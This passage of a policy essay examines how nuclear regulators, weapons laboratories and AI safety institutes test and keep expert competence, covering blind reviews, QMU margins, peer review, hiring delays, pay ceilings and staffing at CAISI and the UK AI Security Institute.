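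A regulator could adopt other practices without warships or military discipline. It could send every new technical employee to the same six-month school, make reviewers write down their dissents and the reasons for their decisions, and have the person who wrote a rule join the inspections that check compliance with it. It could also require its own experts to requalify every few years. The NRC already examines the operators of commercial reactors, so it knows how to write such tests. In a fast-changing field, the school would have to rewrite much of its course for every class.

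Admiral Frank Bowman, who directed the program at the time of the NASA exchange, explained its safety culture to Congress but declined to prescribe changes for NASA (Bowman, 2003, *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). He was probably wise, because the practices depend on one another. Fault reports are of little use unless experienced engineers have time to read them, and a school needs a new class every year to keep good instructors. To adopt these practices after its hiring freeze, the NRC would have to start by recruiting at a steady rate.

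## Checking whether competence has survived

An institution that loses expertise may also lose the ability to notice the loss. Suppose a regulator's only expert on how concrete weakens with age retires. Her colleagues keep reviewing license renewals, but they raise fewer questions about concrete because they don't know what to ask. The reviews get shorter, the power companies complain less, and managers could easily mistake this for an improvement.

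### Counting activity and testing performance

Counts of activity, such as the number of interviews recorded, can rise while difficult skills disappear. So can headcount and training hours, which both go up if the regulator replaces ten veterans with twelve graduates who take more courses.

A better check makes people do the work and compares their answers with a result they don't control. In a blind problem, reviewers work on a case without knowing that someone else already has the answer. A regulator could take an old application in which its staff once found a serious flaw, change the names and give it to today's reviewers. Or it could plant 20 errors in a safety analysis and count how many they catch. Somebody has to know the right answers, so veterans should write the problems before they retire. They should write enough that none has to be reused, because sailors at Charleston cheated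 with a stolen answer key.

Drills test speed and teamwork. A drill is most informative when it is unannounced and the best expert is away, because managers then find out how much the team's skill depends on that person.

Independent recalculation works even when nobody knows the correct answer. A second team gets the same question and data as the first, but not its answer or software. If the results differ, at least one team is wrong. When two teams check the same document for errors, the overlap in what they find also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If the second team caught 60 percent of all errors, its 15 imply a total of 25. Together the teams found 23, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same errors.

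Where an experiment is possible, the best check of competence is to have people predict the result in writing before they see it. This works even when nobody knows the answer in advance, and a senior colleague's reputation can't influence the measurements.

### From nuclear tests to expert judgment

Nuclear tests used to check weapons designers' competence regularly. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies study, calls a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design.

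Nuclear testing was a weaker check on the weapons themselves than its reputation suggests. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002), the United States never carried out enough tests to establish reliability statistically. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories tested one type of stockpile weapon a year. With two exceptions, they used newly made units, which could not show the effects of age, so they relied on surveillance to detect those effects.

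The end of testing therefore removed a check on the designers more than on the stockpile. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore, writes in the essay for the Institute for Advanced Study that nuclear tests had tested people as much as weapons. He also interviewed ten people who attended a two-day meeting in May 1993 where the laboratories' directors tried to persuade Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary that they needed more tests. She had also invited three physicists who favored a ban. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they had the same resources as before. Within a decade, Livermore had gone from insisting tests were essential to saying they were not.

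Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke studied the same change in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), using 13 interviews and program documents. They found that the weapons program had moved the basis of its credibility from tests to expert judgment. The sample is small, and Sims, a sociologist, worked for Los Alamos. But Gusterson, an outsider, reached a similar conclusion, and so did Webster, a manager at Los Alamos. In *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos* (2012), Webster described the transition on a slide as one from "test experience" to "code experience".

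These accounts explain why people trust the laboratories but don't show whether the laboratories deserve that trust. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own excellent judgment. If so, inexperienced designers' confidence is not evidence of their competence, which needs to be tested independently.

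### The yearly assessment

The heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, make formal assessments each year. Under the current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, each assesses the weapons, or the parts of them, for which they are directly responsible.

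The directors and the commander must report to the energy or defense secretary by 1 December. The secretaries send the reports to the president by 1 February. They may add comments but may not change the reports, which protects a director who reports a problem from a secretary who would rather not pass it on. The president forwards the reports and comments to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the directors and the commander brief the congressional defense committees themselves by the end of March.

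An official who thinks an underground nuclear test is necessary must name the test and explain why no alternative would be enough. Each official must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and assess how ready the country is to carry them out. Laboratory directors also give their view of the scientific tools used in the assessment and summarize their critics' findings.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes the assessment as nearly 14 months of work by more than 1,000 staff, leading to a document of about 100 pages and the director's letter. The director of Sandia National Laboratories writes about the non-nuclear parts, which engineers can still test. They do most of this testing at a laboratory in Texas and a test range in Nevada, according to Sandia's *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023).

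The law comes close to requiring a check on competence, because each official must report anything that harms their own ability to make the assessment accurately. A director who believed that the staff could no longer judge some part of a warhead would have to tell the president. This requirement is useful, but it only works if the director has noticed the problem. The reports are classified, so the public can't find out whether any director has ever reported such a problem.

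### How the laboratories review each other

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and each has traditionally used its own computer codes and its own description of how plutonium behaves. When these different methods produce similar answers, the labs have some reason to trust the result.

Since 2003 the law has required each director to use a "red team", with experts from both other laboratories, to challenge the assessment before it goes to Washington. In 2008 the directors and NNSA added the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, in which the director of one design laboratory asks a team at the other to assess particular issues with a weapon. The team builds its own computer model of the weapon, runs its own codes and reports directly to the director who asked.

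The National Academies praise this process because no funding depends on the outcome, so the teams can speak freely. They contrast it with the Reliable Replacement Warhead competition, in which rival teams had to criticize each other's designs at a large meeting in front of military and NNSA officials. The criticism improved both designs, but the laboratories still resented it years later. A drawback of the current process is that the findings go to the person who runs the laboratory they criticize.

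In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories ran a more thorough check, in which two complete teams separately reexamined the W76 warhead, including its design, test history and inspection records. The laboratories then replaced this "dual revalidation" with smaller, less formal reviews that they found less cumbersome. The law still allows but does not require NNSA to set up teams from the other laboratory with full access to test data and the power to run their own experiments.

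Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year related to nuclear weapons, about half of them entirely internal. That number also measures only activity, and it would be more useful to know how many reviews changed a conclusion. Some clearly did. For example, Los Alamos and Livermore compared their descriptions of plutonium, which settled long-standing disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. In another case, reviewers raised a concern, but their work was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to pay for a proper fix.

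The National Academies' committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was healthy but that design competition was not, because no competition since 1992 had produced a complete prototype of a weapon's nuclear parts. It recommended a series of competitions to build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. The Stockpile Responsiveness Program now allows this kind of practice.

### Margins and uncertainties

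The laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty comes from a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, which they began using in 2001. Experts first draw up what GAO described in 2006 as a "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. They then work out the ratio for each factor. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from 2009, splits the uncertainty into two parts, because the weapon might perform worse than expected and might also need more than expected:

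uncertainty = possible shortfall in performance + possible rise in the minimum

Suppose a lighthouse has a backup battery that should last 14 hours, and the lamp has to burn for 10. The margin is 4 hours. The battery might last 1.5 hours less than the engineers expect, and fog might keep the lamp on for an extra half hour, so the uncertainty is 2 hours. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Even if both things go wrong, the battery lasts 12.5 hours and the lamp needs 10.5.

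If extreme cold can take another 3 hours off the battery's life, the uncertainty is really 5 hours and the ratio is 0.8. On a cold, foggy night the battery lasts 9.5 hours and the light goes out an hour early. But if the engineer who knew about the cold has retired, the others will still calculate a ratio of 2. They may even get a higher one if they have also forgotten about the fog. A falling ratio can warn an institution that its equipment is aging, but the calculated ratio doesn't fall when staff forget a source of uncertainty.

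The laboratories know that their estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain, so they want a ratio well above 1. How far above depends partly on how they define "uncertainty", and in 2009 they had not agreed whether it meant one standard deviation or two. The same battery could have a ratio of 4 under the first definition and 2 under the second. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value is worse than a one-standard-deviation allowance about 16 percent of the time, and worse than a two-standard-deviation one about 2 percent of the time.

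A single ratio can also hide whether a failure would affect one unit or all of them. If one battery in ten has a random defect, adding a second battery cuts the chance of losing power from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if the engineers are 90 percent sure that they understand the battery's chemistry, and every battery will fail if they are wrong, adding a second battery still leaves a 10 percent chance of losing power. Lost expertise is more likely to create this shared risk, because a misunderstanding applies to every weapon of the same type.

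QMU helped Los Alamos close a nine-year-old investigation into a possible defect, and led to two design changes that should increase one warhead's margin. However, according to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the 2007 assessment explicitly applied the method only to the one measure the laboratories considered most important for each warhead. NNSA told Congress that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured that.

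Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) still depends on designers' judgment about which factors to include and whether a changed weapon is similar enough to one that was tested successfully in Nevada. The National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* concludes that QMU will work only if the laboratories keep good staff, particularly weapons designers.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

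One objection to all of these reviews is that the reviewers learned the subject in the same places, from the same teachers, as the people they review. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in five. If they miss errors independently, both will miss only one error in 25. But if one error in ten is of a kind that nobody with their training would recognize, both will miss at least one in ten, and adding more reviewers with the same training can't bring the rate below that.

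Sandia staff made a mathematical error in a safety feature of a warhead's arming and firing system, and in-house reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems caught it. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study aging plutonium, and both design laboratories adopted it. Yet when the National Academies' committee visited Sandia in 2014, it found that component reviews only occasionally included outside technical experts.

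The design laboratories may also be growing more alike. Staff move between them, and the government has encouraged them to share codes and methods. Sharing saves money, but two teams that use the same code will agree even when the code is wrong.

The laboratories' defenders reasonably reply that few people outside the weapons community know enough to repeat a full assessment. The National Academies accepted in 2009 that an outside body could review the laboratories' approach but not carry out its own analysis. Even Strategic Command's independent advisers include retired weapons designers, who can disagree with their former colleagues but had the same training.

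The objection is right about the risk, but it doesn't follow that outsiders should take over the assessment. They can check the parts that don't require knowledge of a whole weapon, such as the mathematics and statistics, as JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) recommends. NNSA expects to have new estimates by fiscal 2030 of how each weapon type's margins and uncertainties change as its plutonium ages. Some of the statistics rely on old data collected for other purposes. JASON calls such analyses "difficult, and risky" and wants rigorous external review of them. For the rest, the best protection is experiment, because the results don't depend on the assessors' training. JASON also urges the laboratories to carry out the delayed subcritical experiments in Nevada before fiscal 2030 if possible.

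### Checking a regulator

A national regulator has no domestic rival with the same job, so its reviewers have to come from abroad. At a country's request, the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service sends a team of mostly senior staff from other countries' regulators. The host first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. The visitors then spend a week or two reading documents, interviewing staff and watching inspections. They publish recommendations and usually return a few years later to see what the host has done about them.

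In January 2016 an IAEA team visited Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the Fukushima accident. The team said the authority needed to attract experienced staff and build up its technical competence, and that Japan should change its laws to allow more effective inspections. Japan amended the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in April 2020. The IAEA's follow-up mission came in January 2020, too early to see the new system in full operation.

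Foreign regulators on review missions have different habits from their hosts, so they can notice problems the hosts overlook. But they mainly examine whether the host has suitable rules, training and staff. A mission could test performance more directly by bringing a safety analysis with planted errors and asking the host's reviewers to find them. The missions are voluntary, though, and some governments might hesitate to invite a team that did this.

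Regulators also check people one at a time. At the NRC, a new inspector takes courses, accompanies experienced inspectors and then answers questions from a qualification board. Staff who examine reactor operators must first qualify as examiners. These steps show that someone was competent at the start. To check again years later, the regulator could have two examiners grade the same operator separately, or send a second inspector to a plant without sharing the first inspector's findings. If the two often disagree, at least one of them needs more training.

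Audits are another kind of check. The NRC inspector general's staff survey a program, collect evidence, report their findings and then follow each recommendation until the commission has dealt with it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists two audit and evaluation reports on the commission in the six months to March 2026, when the agency was losing staff quickly. One covered its financial statements and the other its most serious management challenges, so neither would show whether an engineer can still spot a bad calculation.

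Auditors don't need to know much about reactors to establish that a workforce plan ignored resignations, as the inspector general's auditors did in 2022. But they need another earthquake specialist to check whether a reviewer's earthquake analysis is right. The inspector general's office has technical advisers and could hire such specialists for a few days to redo a random sample of the NRC's finished reviews.

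### Warning signs

Some signs of lost competence appear in ordinary work long before anything fails. They can have innocent explanations, so each needs a test.

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Reviews get faster and raise fewer questions | Plant known errors in a mock application and count how many the reviewers catch |
| Staff can run a computer code but can't say where it might be wrong | Have them write down a prediction and its uncertainty before an experiment |
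| Stated uncertainties shrink although nobody has collected new data | Count how often past results fell outside the stated range |
| Two review teams almost always agree | Ask a third team to repeat the calculation with different software |
| Everyone sends difficult questions to the same person | Run an unannounced drill while that person is away |
| Staff accept contractors' reports without changes | Give them a contractor's report with a serious flaw |
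| Nearly everyone passes the qualification exam | Have an outside examiner write new questions |

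## Hiring and keeping experts whom industry pays more

When a regulator has nobody left who can check an earthquake analysis, its attempt to hire someone may fail because no suitable person applies, because the best candidate takes another job while waiting for the paperwork, or because the new specialist leaves after four years. Higher starting pay may attract more applicants, but it won't shorten a five-month hiring process, and faster hiring won't help keep an experienced engineer who has an offer from a reactor company. An agency can find out which problem it has by counting the qualified applicants for each post, the offers people turn down, and the departures by years of service.

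### Slow hiring at the NRC

In fiscal 2023 the NRC wanted to hire 400 people and hired 281 from outside. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024), it took an average of 148 days from identifying a vacancy to the new employee's first day. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, has a goal of 80 days. The rest of the government averaged 101 days, and the NRC ranked 23rd of 24 mid-sized agencies. The NRC's own slides give a higher figure for 2023, 159 days, and 137 days for 2024.

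The commission did not know how many recruits it had lost to the delay. Its records for that year listed 161 candidates who had turned down an offer, more than one for every two people it hired. Half of the entries did not usefully explain why, so managers couldn't tell whether these candidates had chosen a better salary or location, or an employer that hired faster. Managers also couldn't tell which step was slowest. Security checks start only after a candidate accepts, and for only about half of cases had staff recorded the date they sent the papers for checking.

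The auditors blamed a cumbersome process and overworked personnel staff. The personnel office itself had high turnover, and new staff took a long time to learn the job. One specialist said it could take two years to get used to "the NRC way" of doing things. A former specialist needed 35 minutes to enter an update on one vacancy into three computer systems. Managers had no access to the tracking system, so they had to ask the specialists for updates, which slowed the specialists down further.

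Much of this work may be unnecessary, because NRC posts are exempt from the usual civil service hiring rules but the commission runs its own similar competitive system. The Office of Personnel Management suggested that it make more use of its exemption. The Federation of American Scientists found the commission slow to reconcile its flexible hiring powers with the direct hiring that other agencies use. In January 2025 the commission replied that a contractor was helping it review the whole process, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General left all five of the audit's recommendations open.

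Slow hiring does more damage where people leave sooner. Suppose an agency starts looking for a replacement only when a post becomes vacant, and takes 148 days to fill it. If each person stays for ten years, the post is empty about 4 percent of the time. If each stays for two years, it is empty about 17 percent of the time, and cutting the delay to 80 days would reduce that to 10 percent. An institution that relies on short appointments therefore gains the most from hiring faster, or from advertising before the previous person's term ends.

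The inspector general was more positive about retention, judging it effective. Attrition in fiscal 2023 was 7.4 percent, and staff surveys were favorable. The NRC offered flexible hours, telework, tuition payments, childcare subsidies and performance awards. But attrition in individual offices ranged from zero to almost 15 percent, and the auditors did not test which benefits kept people from leaving. They finished their fieldwork in June 2024, before the administration ordered staff back to the office. After that order, departing staff named telework flexibility among their most common reasons for leaving. Other things changed at the same time, but this suggests that telework, which cost the agency almost nothing, may have helped keep some of its experts.

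### The ADVANCE Act's unused powers

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors, which gave the NRC's chairman new powers over staffing. The U.S. Code's *Direct hire authority* sets them out. For highly specialized posts, and others that the commission considers necessary, the chairman can:

- appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly, with up to 210 of them serving at any time
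- appoint up to 20 more people a year to posts lasting no more than four years
- set pay outside the usual federal scale, for existing staff as well as new ones
- pay a hiring bonus of up to $25,000 to people appointed directly, and a performance bonus of up to $25,000 no more than once every five years

None of these powers covers the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of managers. The first three expire in September 2034, though the commission can extend them to 2039 by certifying that it needs them.

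The pay power is more useful in the middle of a career than at the top. The ceiling is the third level of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials, and was $207,500 in 2025. The ordinary scale stopped at $195,200, so an engineer already at that maximum could gain only about 6 percent. But if a reactor company offered $170,000 to a 35-year-old fuel specialist in a grade that pays $130,000, the chairman could match the offer without promoting her to a management job that she may not want and might do badly.

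The commission has hardly used the Act. When senators asked in August 2025 how it had used the new hiring and pay powers, it replied in its *August Senate EPW Request* that it had made 27 hires with "direct hire authorities". Those hires must have relied on other powers, because the NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, from April 2026, says the commission had not needed the Act's own hiring and pay powers. The commission planned to pay the performance bonuses, and had used older powers to offer retention payments to people considering outside jobs.

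The commission explained that it expected a reorganization and greater efficiency to reduce its needs. That is a fair reason to leave a hiring power unused during a hiring freeze, but a poor reason to leave the pay power unused, because the commission warns in the same document that lower federal pay "significantly challenges" its ability to keep experienced engineers. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC forecasts up to $5.5M in ADVANCE Act pay increases* puts the commission's estimate for new hires and higher pay at $2.3 million to $5.5 million over two years. The higher figure would have covered an extra $27,500 a year for each of 100 specialists.

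The performance bonuses could also reward speed over safety. The law gives four examples of exceptional performance. Two concern "timely and efficient" licensing reviews, and none mentions finding a safety problem. The chairman can and should reward other achievements, because an engineer who delays a license for good reason has done the job at least as well as one who finishes early.

In July 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would raise the pay of senior NRC staff by up to 10 percent, according to *Menendez Applauds Advancement of Bill Strengthening Nuclear Safety and Safeguarding Communities*, from Congressman Rob Menendez's office. The bill would help the staff who benefit least from the Act's ceiling. But because the existing powers are unused, lawmakers have no evidence about how many engineers higher pay would keep.

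### Why laboratories pay more than their supervisors

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them. NNSA still controls much of what the contractors can spend on pay, because the government covers the cost. *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that when the laboratories were losing people to the technology industry, NNSA let them raise salaries mid-year for the first time and gave them more money for promotions. NNSA could approve those raises within its budget, but it could not do the same for the federal employees who supervise the laboratories' programs, because their pay depends on a grade and a legal ceiling.

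The arrangement helps the laboratories compete for staff, but it makes supervision harder. A federal official who understands a warhead program well enough to question the contractor is also someone the contractor would like to hire. In May 2024 GAO reported that about 1,800 federal staff at NNSA were overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, roughly one for every 31. NNSA's budget plans provided for as many federal staff as its 2018 study found it needed, but remained about 200 positions short of the number in its 2020 study. Higher pay and better recruiting would not have filled those 200 positions, because NNSA had not requested the money for them.

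NNSA had also tried incentive payments and more recruiting events, but it had not regularly checked the results and didn't know which events produced the most candidates. GAO recommended that it measure outcomes. By February 2026 NNSA had set up a working group and some performance measures, but the recommendation was still open. In October 2025 NNSA also finished a tool to track how its offices responded to the government's annual staff survey, but the government had already canceled that year's survey.

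### Leaving after three to seven years

Better pay did not end early departures at Sandia. In early 2024 its director, James Peery, said that pay was getting "closer and closer to market conditions" but that people with three to seven years' service were still leaving in disproportionate numbers (ExchangeMonitor, *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs, directors say*, 2024). Peery attributed the losses in Albuquerque to schools, crime and health care. At Sandia's smaller site in California, a new employee on a single income could expect a long wait before buying a house.

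Peery gave no departure rates, and a laboratory that has recently hired thousands of people will have many leavers with short service even if nothing is wrong. Still, the pattern makes sense, because new staff take years to learn the work, and by then other employers value them more. The NRC describes the same pattern in its budget document. It recruits well at entry level and spends heavily on training, but struggles to keep people as they approach their highest market value because the gap between federal and private pay usually widens with experience.

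An engineer who takes three years to become proficient and leaves after five gives the employer only two fully productive years. Persuading that engineer to stay for eight years would raise the total to five. Shortening the training by a year would give three, even if the engineer still left after five, so Peery's response at Sandia sensibly included faster training. The NRC also tried faster training in a pilot program for resident inspectors, and trainees reached basic qualification one to two months sooner. The commission's slides describe them as being as capable at that stage as traditionally trained inspectors were at full qualification, though an outside examiner has more reason than the program's managers to test that claim strictly.

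Retention bonuses can pay for themselves, but only if the agency targets people who are likely to leave. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 and gets a 25 percent bonus for three years, at a total cost of $112,500. If the engineer left, a replacement on the same salary might do half as much work during those three years, so the agency would lose $225,000 worth of work. The bonuses therefore pay for themselves if at least half of the recipients would otherwise have left. At the NRC's usual attrition of about 7 percent a year, about 20 percent of staff would leave within three years, so a bonus for everyone would mostly go to people who were staying anyway.

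The commission offers its payments to staff in hard-to-fill posts and to those considering other jobs. The second group is harder to manage fairly, since employees soon learn that they can get a raise by looking for another job. It would make more sense to pay people with rare skills, especially those whose replacements need five years of training.

Los Alamos offers variety as well as money. Its director at the time, Thomas Mason, described how someone could start in unclassified science, move into weapons work and later switch to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, all at one laboratory. Someone who is bored after five years can change jobs, and the laboratory keeps their knowledge. The laboratory hired 2,500 people in 2023, about three times its normal yearly number, and couldn't find enough housing for them. An agency with 50 staff has far fewer jobs, but can still let people move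 between testing, research and policy.

### AI oversight bodies in late 2026

Public bodies that test AI face a wider pay gap with industry than any nuclear agency does. But CAISI, the American center, has a more urgent problem than pay. The table compares CAISI with its British counterpart.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
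| Leadership | No permanent head since July 2026 | An interim director as of May 2026 |
| Pay ceiling for technical staff | $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale in 2025 | £145,000, about $195,000 |
| Who can apply for technical posts | US citizens | People of almost any nationality |
| Research | Has stopped publishing its findings | Publishes some, keeps much private |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. At $250,000 per employee, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At AI companies' salaries, it might cover fewer than 20.

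The center has also lost two directors. The first lasted less than a week in April 2026. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) names him as Collin Burns and cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that officials might alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

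Most people who know how frontier models work learned it at one of a few companies. If the report about Burns is right, a past job at one of those companies can end a career in government, so qualified candidates have good reason not to apply to the center, whatever the salary.

Few people can apply for now. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks. None is hiring, though one takes research associates through a National Academies program. With no vacancies, the agency can't have a shortage of applicants in the usual sense. It first needs money for posts, and then a director who stays long enough to fill them.

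Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its *Careers* page also lists no open technical roles, but the institute is larger and was advertising research posts until the end of September, so it may simply have filled them. It has lost senior people too, including a chief scientist and a research director, whom the same page quotes on the attractions of working there.

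The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and needs lawyers as well as technical staff. In 2024 the European Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 people. It recruited the first technology specialists as contract agents, who are temporary employees on the Commission's fixed pay scale. As at the NRC, officials can't simply raise one person's salary to match a company's offer.

### The pay gap for one job

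The AI Security Institute hires researchers to get past the safeguards on AI models, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers, depending on experience. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 almost doubles the base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary only, which comes to about £21,600, or 15 percent of the total salary.

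The package is therefore worth about £167,000 a year, or $224,000 at the exchange rate that The New York Times used. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reports that the median software engineer in industry earns more than $500,000. That is at least $276,000 a year more than the package, and more than twice as much. The same calculation gives a mid-level researcher on £110,000 a package of about $172,000, and the industry engineer earns almost three times that.

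The comparison is rough. Mahmood's figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees, and probably reflects mainly American jobs and includes company shares. A researcher in London might be offered less, and software engineering is somewhat different work. But the comparison sets the institute's best-paid researchers against an average engineer, and the best researchers can earn far more. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

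The British pay ceiling is almost the same as the American one in dollars, so Britain has not built a larger institute by matching industry pay. The ceiling is more competitive in London, where other employers generally pay less than in San Francisco, but Britain's bigger budget, quicker access to new models and willingness to hire foreigners probably matter more.

### Raising the ceiling

A government can give technical staff their own pay scale, and the usual precedent is American financial regulators. In 1989 Congress told the federal banking regulators to set pay outside the ordinary government scale but keep it comparable with one another's, and in 2002 it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom. Most of these agencies cover their costs by charging the firms they regulate, so raises don't compete with other public spending for tax money. The NRC also charges the companies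 it licenses, but it cites the effect on those fees as a reason for caution about salaries.

The precedent shows that Congress will accept higher pay for regulators with rare skills, but it is harder to tell how many people the extra money keeps. The Securities and Exchange Commission got its new pay scale soon after the dot-com crash, when private firms were hiring less. Similarly, when Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil, said in 2024 that recruitment and retention were in good shape, she credited both the better pay package and a downturn in the technology industry. Because the two happened together, a laboratory can't tell from its own attrition how much each contributed. Comparing jobs that got a raise with similar jobs that didn't would give a better answer.

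Britain could afford to pay more. Paying all 100 of the institute's employees the maximum salary and pension contribution would cost about $22 million, a little over a quarter of its yearly budget. Doubling the pay of its 20 most important researchers would add roughly $4 million. The obstacle is political. A minister would have to explain why a 30-year-old researcher earns more than the prime minister, and colleagues on ordinary civil service pay might resent it.

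A technical allowance partly avoids this problem because it leaves the normal pay scale in place. The AI Security Institute offers the same allowances in its *Expression of Interest* advertisement, an open call for people whose ideas don't fit its current teams. Officials can adjust an allowance as the market changes, but an employee who depends on it for nearly half of their salary may worry that a future government will cut it.

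American agencies can use bonuses in a similar way, but a cap on total pay limits them. According to Mahmood, agencies can add 25 percent to an employee's salary, or 50 percent with permission, as long as the total stays below $250,600. A specialist earning $195,200 would get $244,000 with the smaller bonus and reach the cap with the larger one. The cap is 28 percent above that specialist's salary, but only half of what the median engineer earns in industry. Officials can ask for an exemption for critical positions, but each exemption reduces the number of staff that a center with $10 million a year can employ.

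### Borrowing people for a year or two

Fellowships bring people into government for a fixed term, and secondments bring them in on loan from their usual employer. Both make low pay easier to accept, because a researcher who wouldn't give up $300,000 a year for twenty years may do so for two. Some of the British institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty".

Not all federal hiring programs are short of applicants. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which recruits groups of 1,000 technologists to work in federal agencies for one or two years. Mahmood reports that over 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. They only had to fill in a web form, which is easier than turning down a job at a frontier company, so this doesn't prove that the program can attract people who know how to test the most advanced models.

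The main drawback of fellowships is short tenure. If a fellow needs six months to learn how an agency works, a one-year term leaves six months of useful work and a two-year term leaves eighteen. The agency must also keep enough permanent staff to choose the fellows' projects and remember what earlier fellows found. For testing AI, renewable two-year terms would probably be better than one-year terms, because a new evaluator has to learn the agency's tools and win the trust of the companies that provide models.

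Conflicts of interest are the other drawback. Mahmood proposes a part-time reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. This might work well for building an agency's software, but it would be a bad way to staff safety tests, because an evaluator could judge a model one day and work for its developer or a competitor the next. Universities and nonprofit groups can lend staff under an existing federal program. Their employees are less likely to have such a direct stake, though some will hope for a job at an AI company later.

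People who leave a company may still own its shares. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold an early investment in Anthropic after joining. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. At those values, $10,000 of shares would have grown to as much as $2.25 million, before dilution by later investors. Few candidates would give up a gain that large, and an extra $50,000 in salary would hardly affect their decision.

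An agency could let new staff keep shares in a company if they stay out of any work that affects it, but this leaves fewer people to do that work. If three of eight evaluators own shares in the same developer, only five can test its models. The loss would be worst when the excluded evaluators are former employees who know the most about the model. Requiring new staff to sell their shares is the cleaner rule for people who judge safety. A blanket ban on hiring from industry would be worse than either rule, because it would exclude many of the people who know the technology best.

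### Unusual work and quicker clearance

Agencies can also offer work that companies can't. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back because of its hacking abilities. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the job over one in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His choice alone is weak evidence for a policy, but the institute has filled about 100 posts at salaries well below the market, so the work must appeal to a fair number of people.

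Access to companies' models helps attract staff and costs little, but the companies could end it, and neither institute can rely on money to attract people if they do. Publishing also matters, because a researcher who leaves after two years can show several good papers to the next employer. If CAISSI's staff can't publish their findings, the job becomes harder to justify to themselves and to a future employer, even if the work is excellent.

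Security clearance is a problem for both kinds of institution. Britain sponsors visas for technical staff, but its two more common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A Canadian researcher could join the institute next month and start testing public models, but might have to wait two years for some of the secret work. CAISSI avoids some of these delays by hiring only citizens, but this excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

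An agency can shorten the wait by starting the checks when a candidate reaches the final interview, and by giving new staff unclassified work in the meantime. It would waste some money on checks for people who then turn down the job. A weapons laboratory can't reasonably risk a warhead design by letting people see secrets before the checks are complete, even though that would be faster still, and an AI institute should be almost as careful with a company's unreleased model. As a simpler first step, the NRC could record the date it sends each new employee's papers to be checked.

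## When expertise goes out of date

Companies keep releasing AI models while an agency runs security checks on a new AI evaluator, so some of the knowledge that got her the job may be useless by the time she can see secret models. An earthquake specialist at a nuclear regulator can wait just as long for clearance without this problem, because the reactor and its foundations stay the same.

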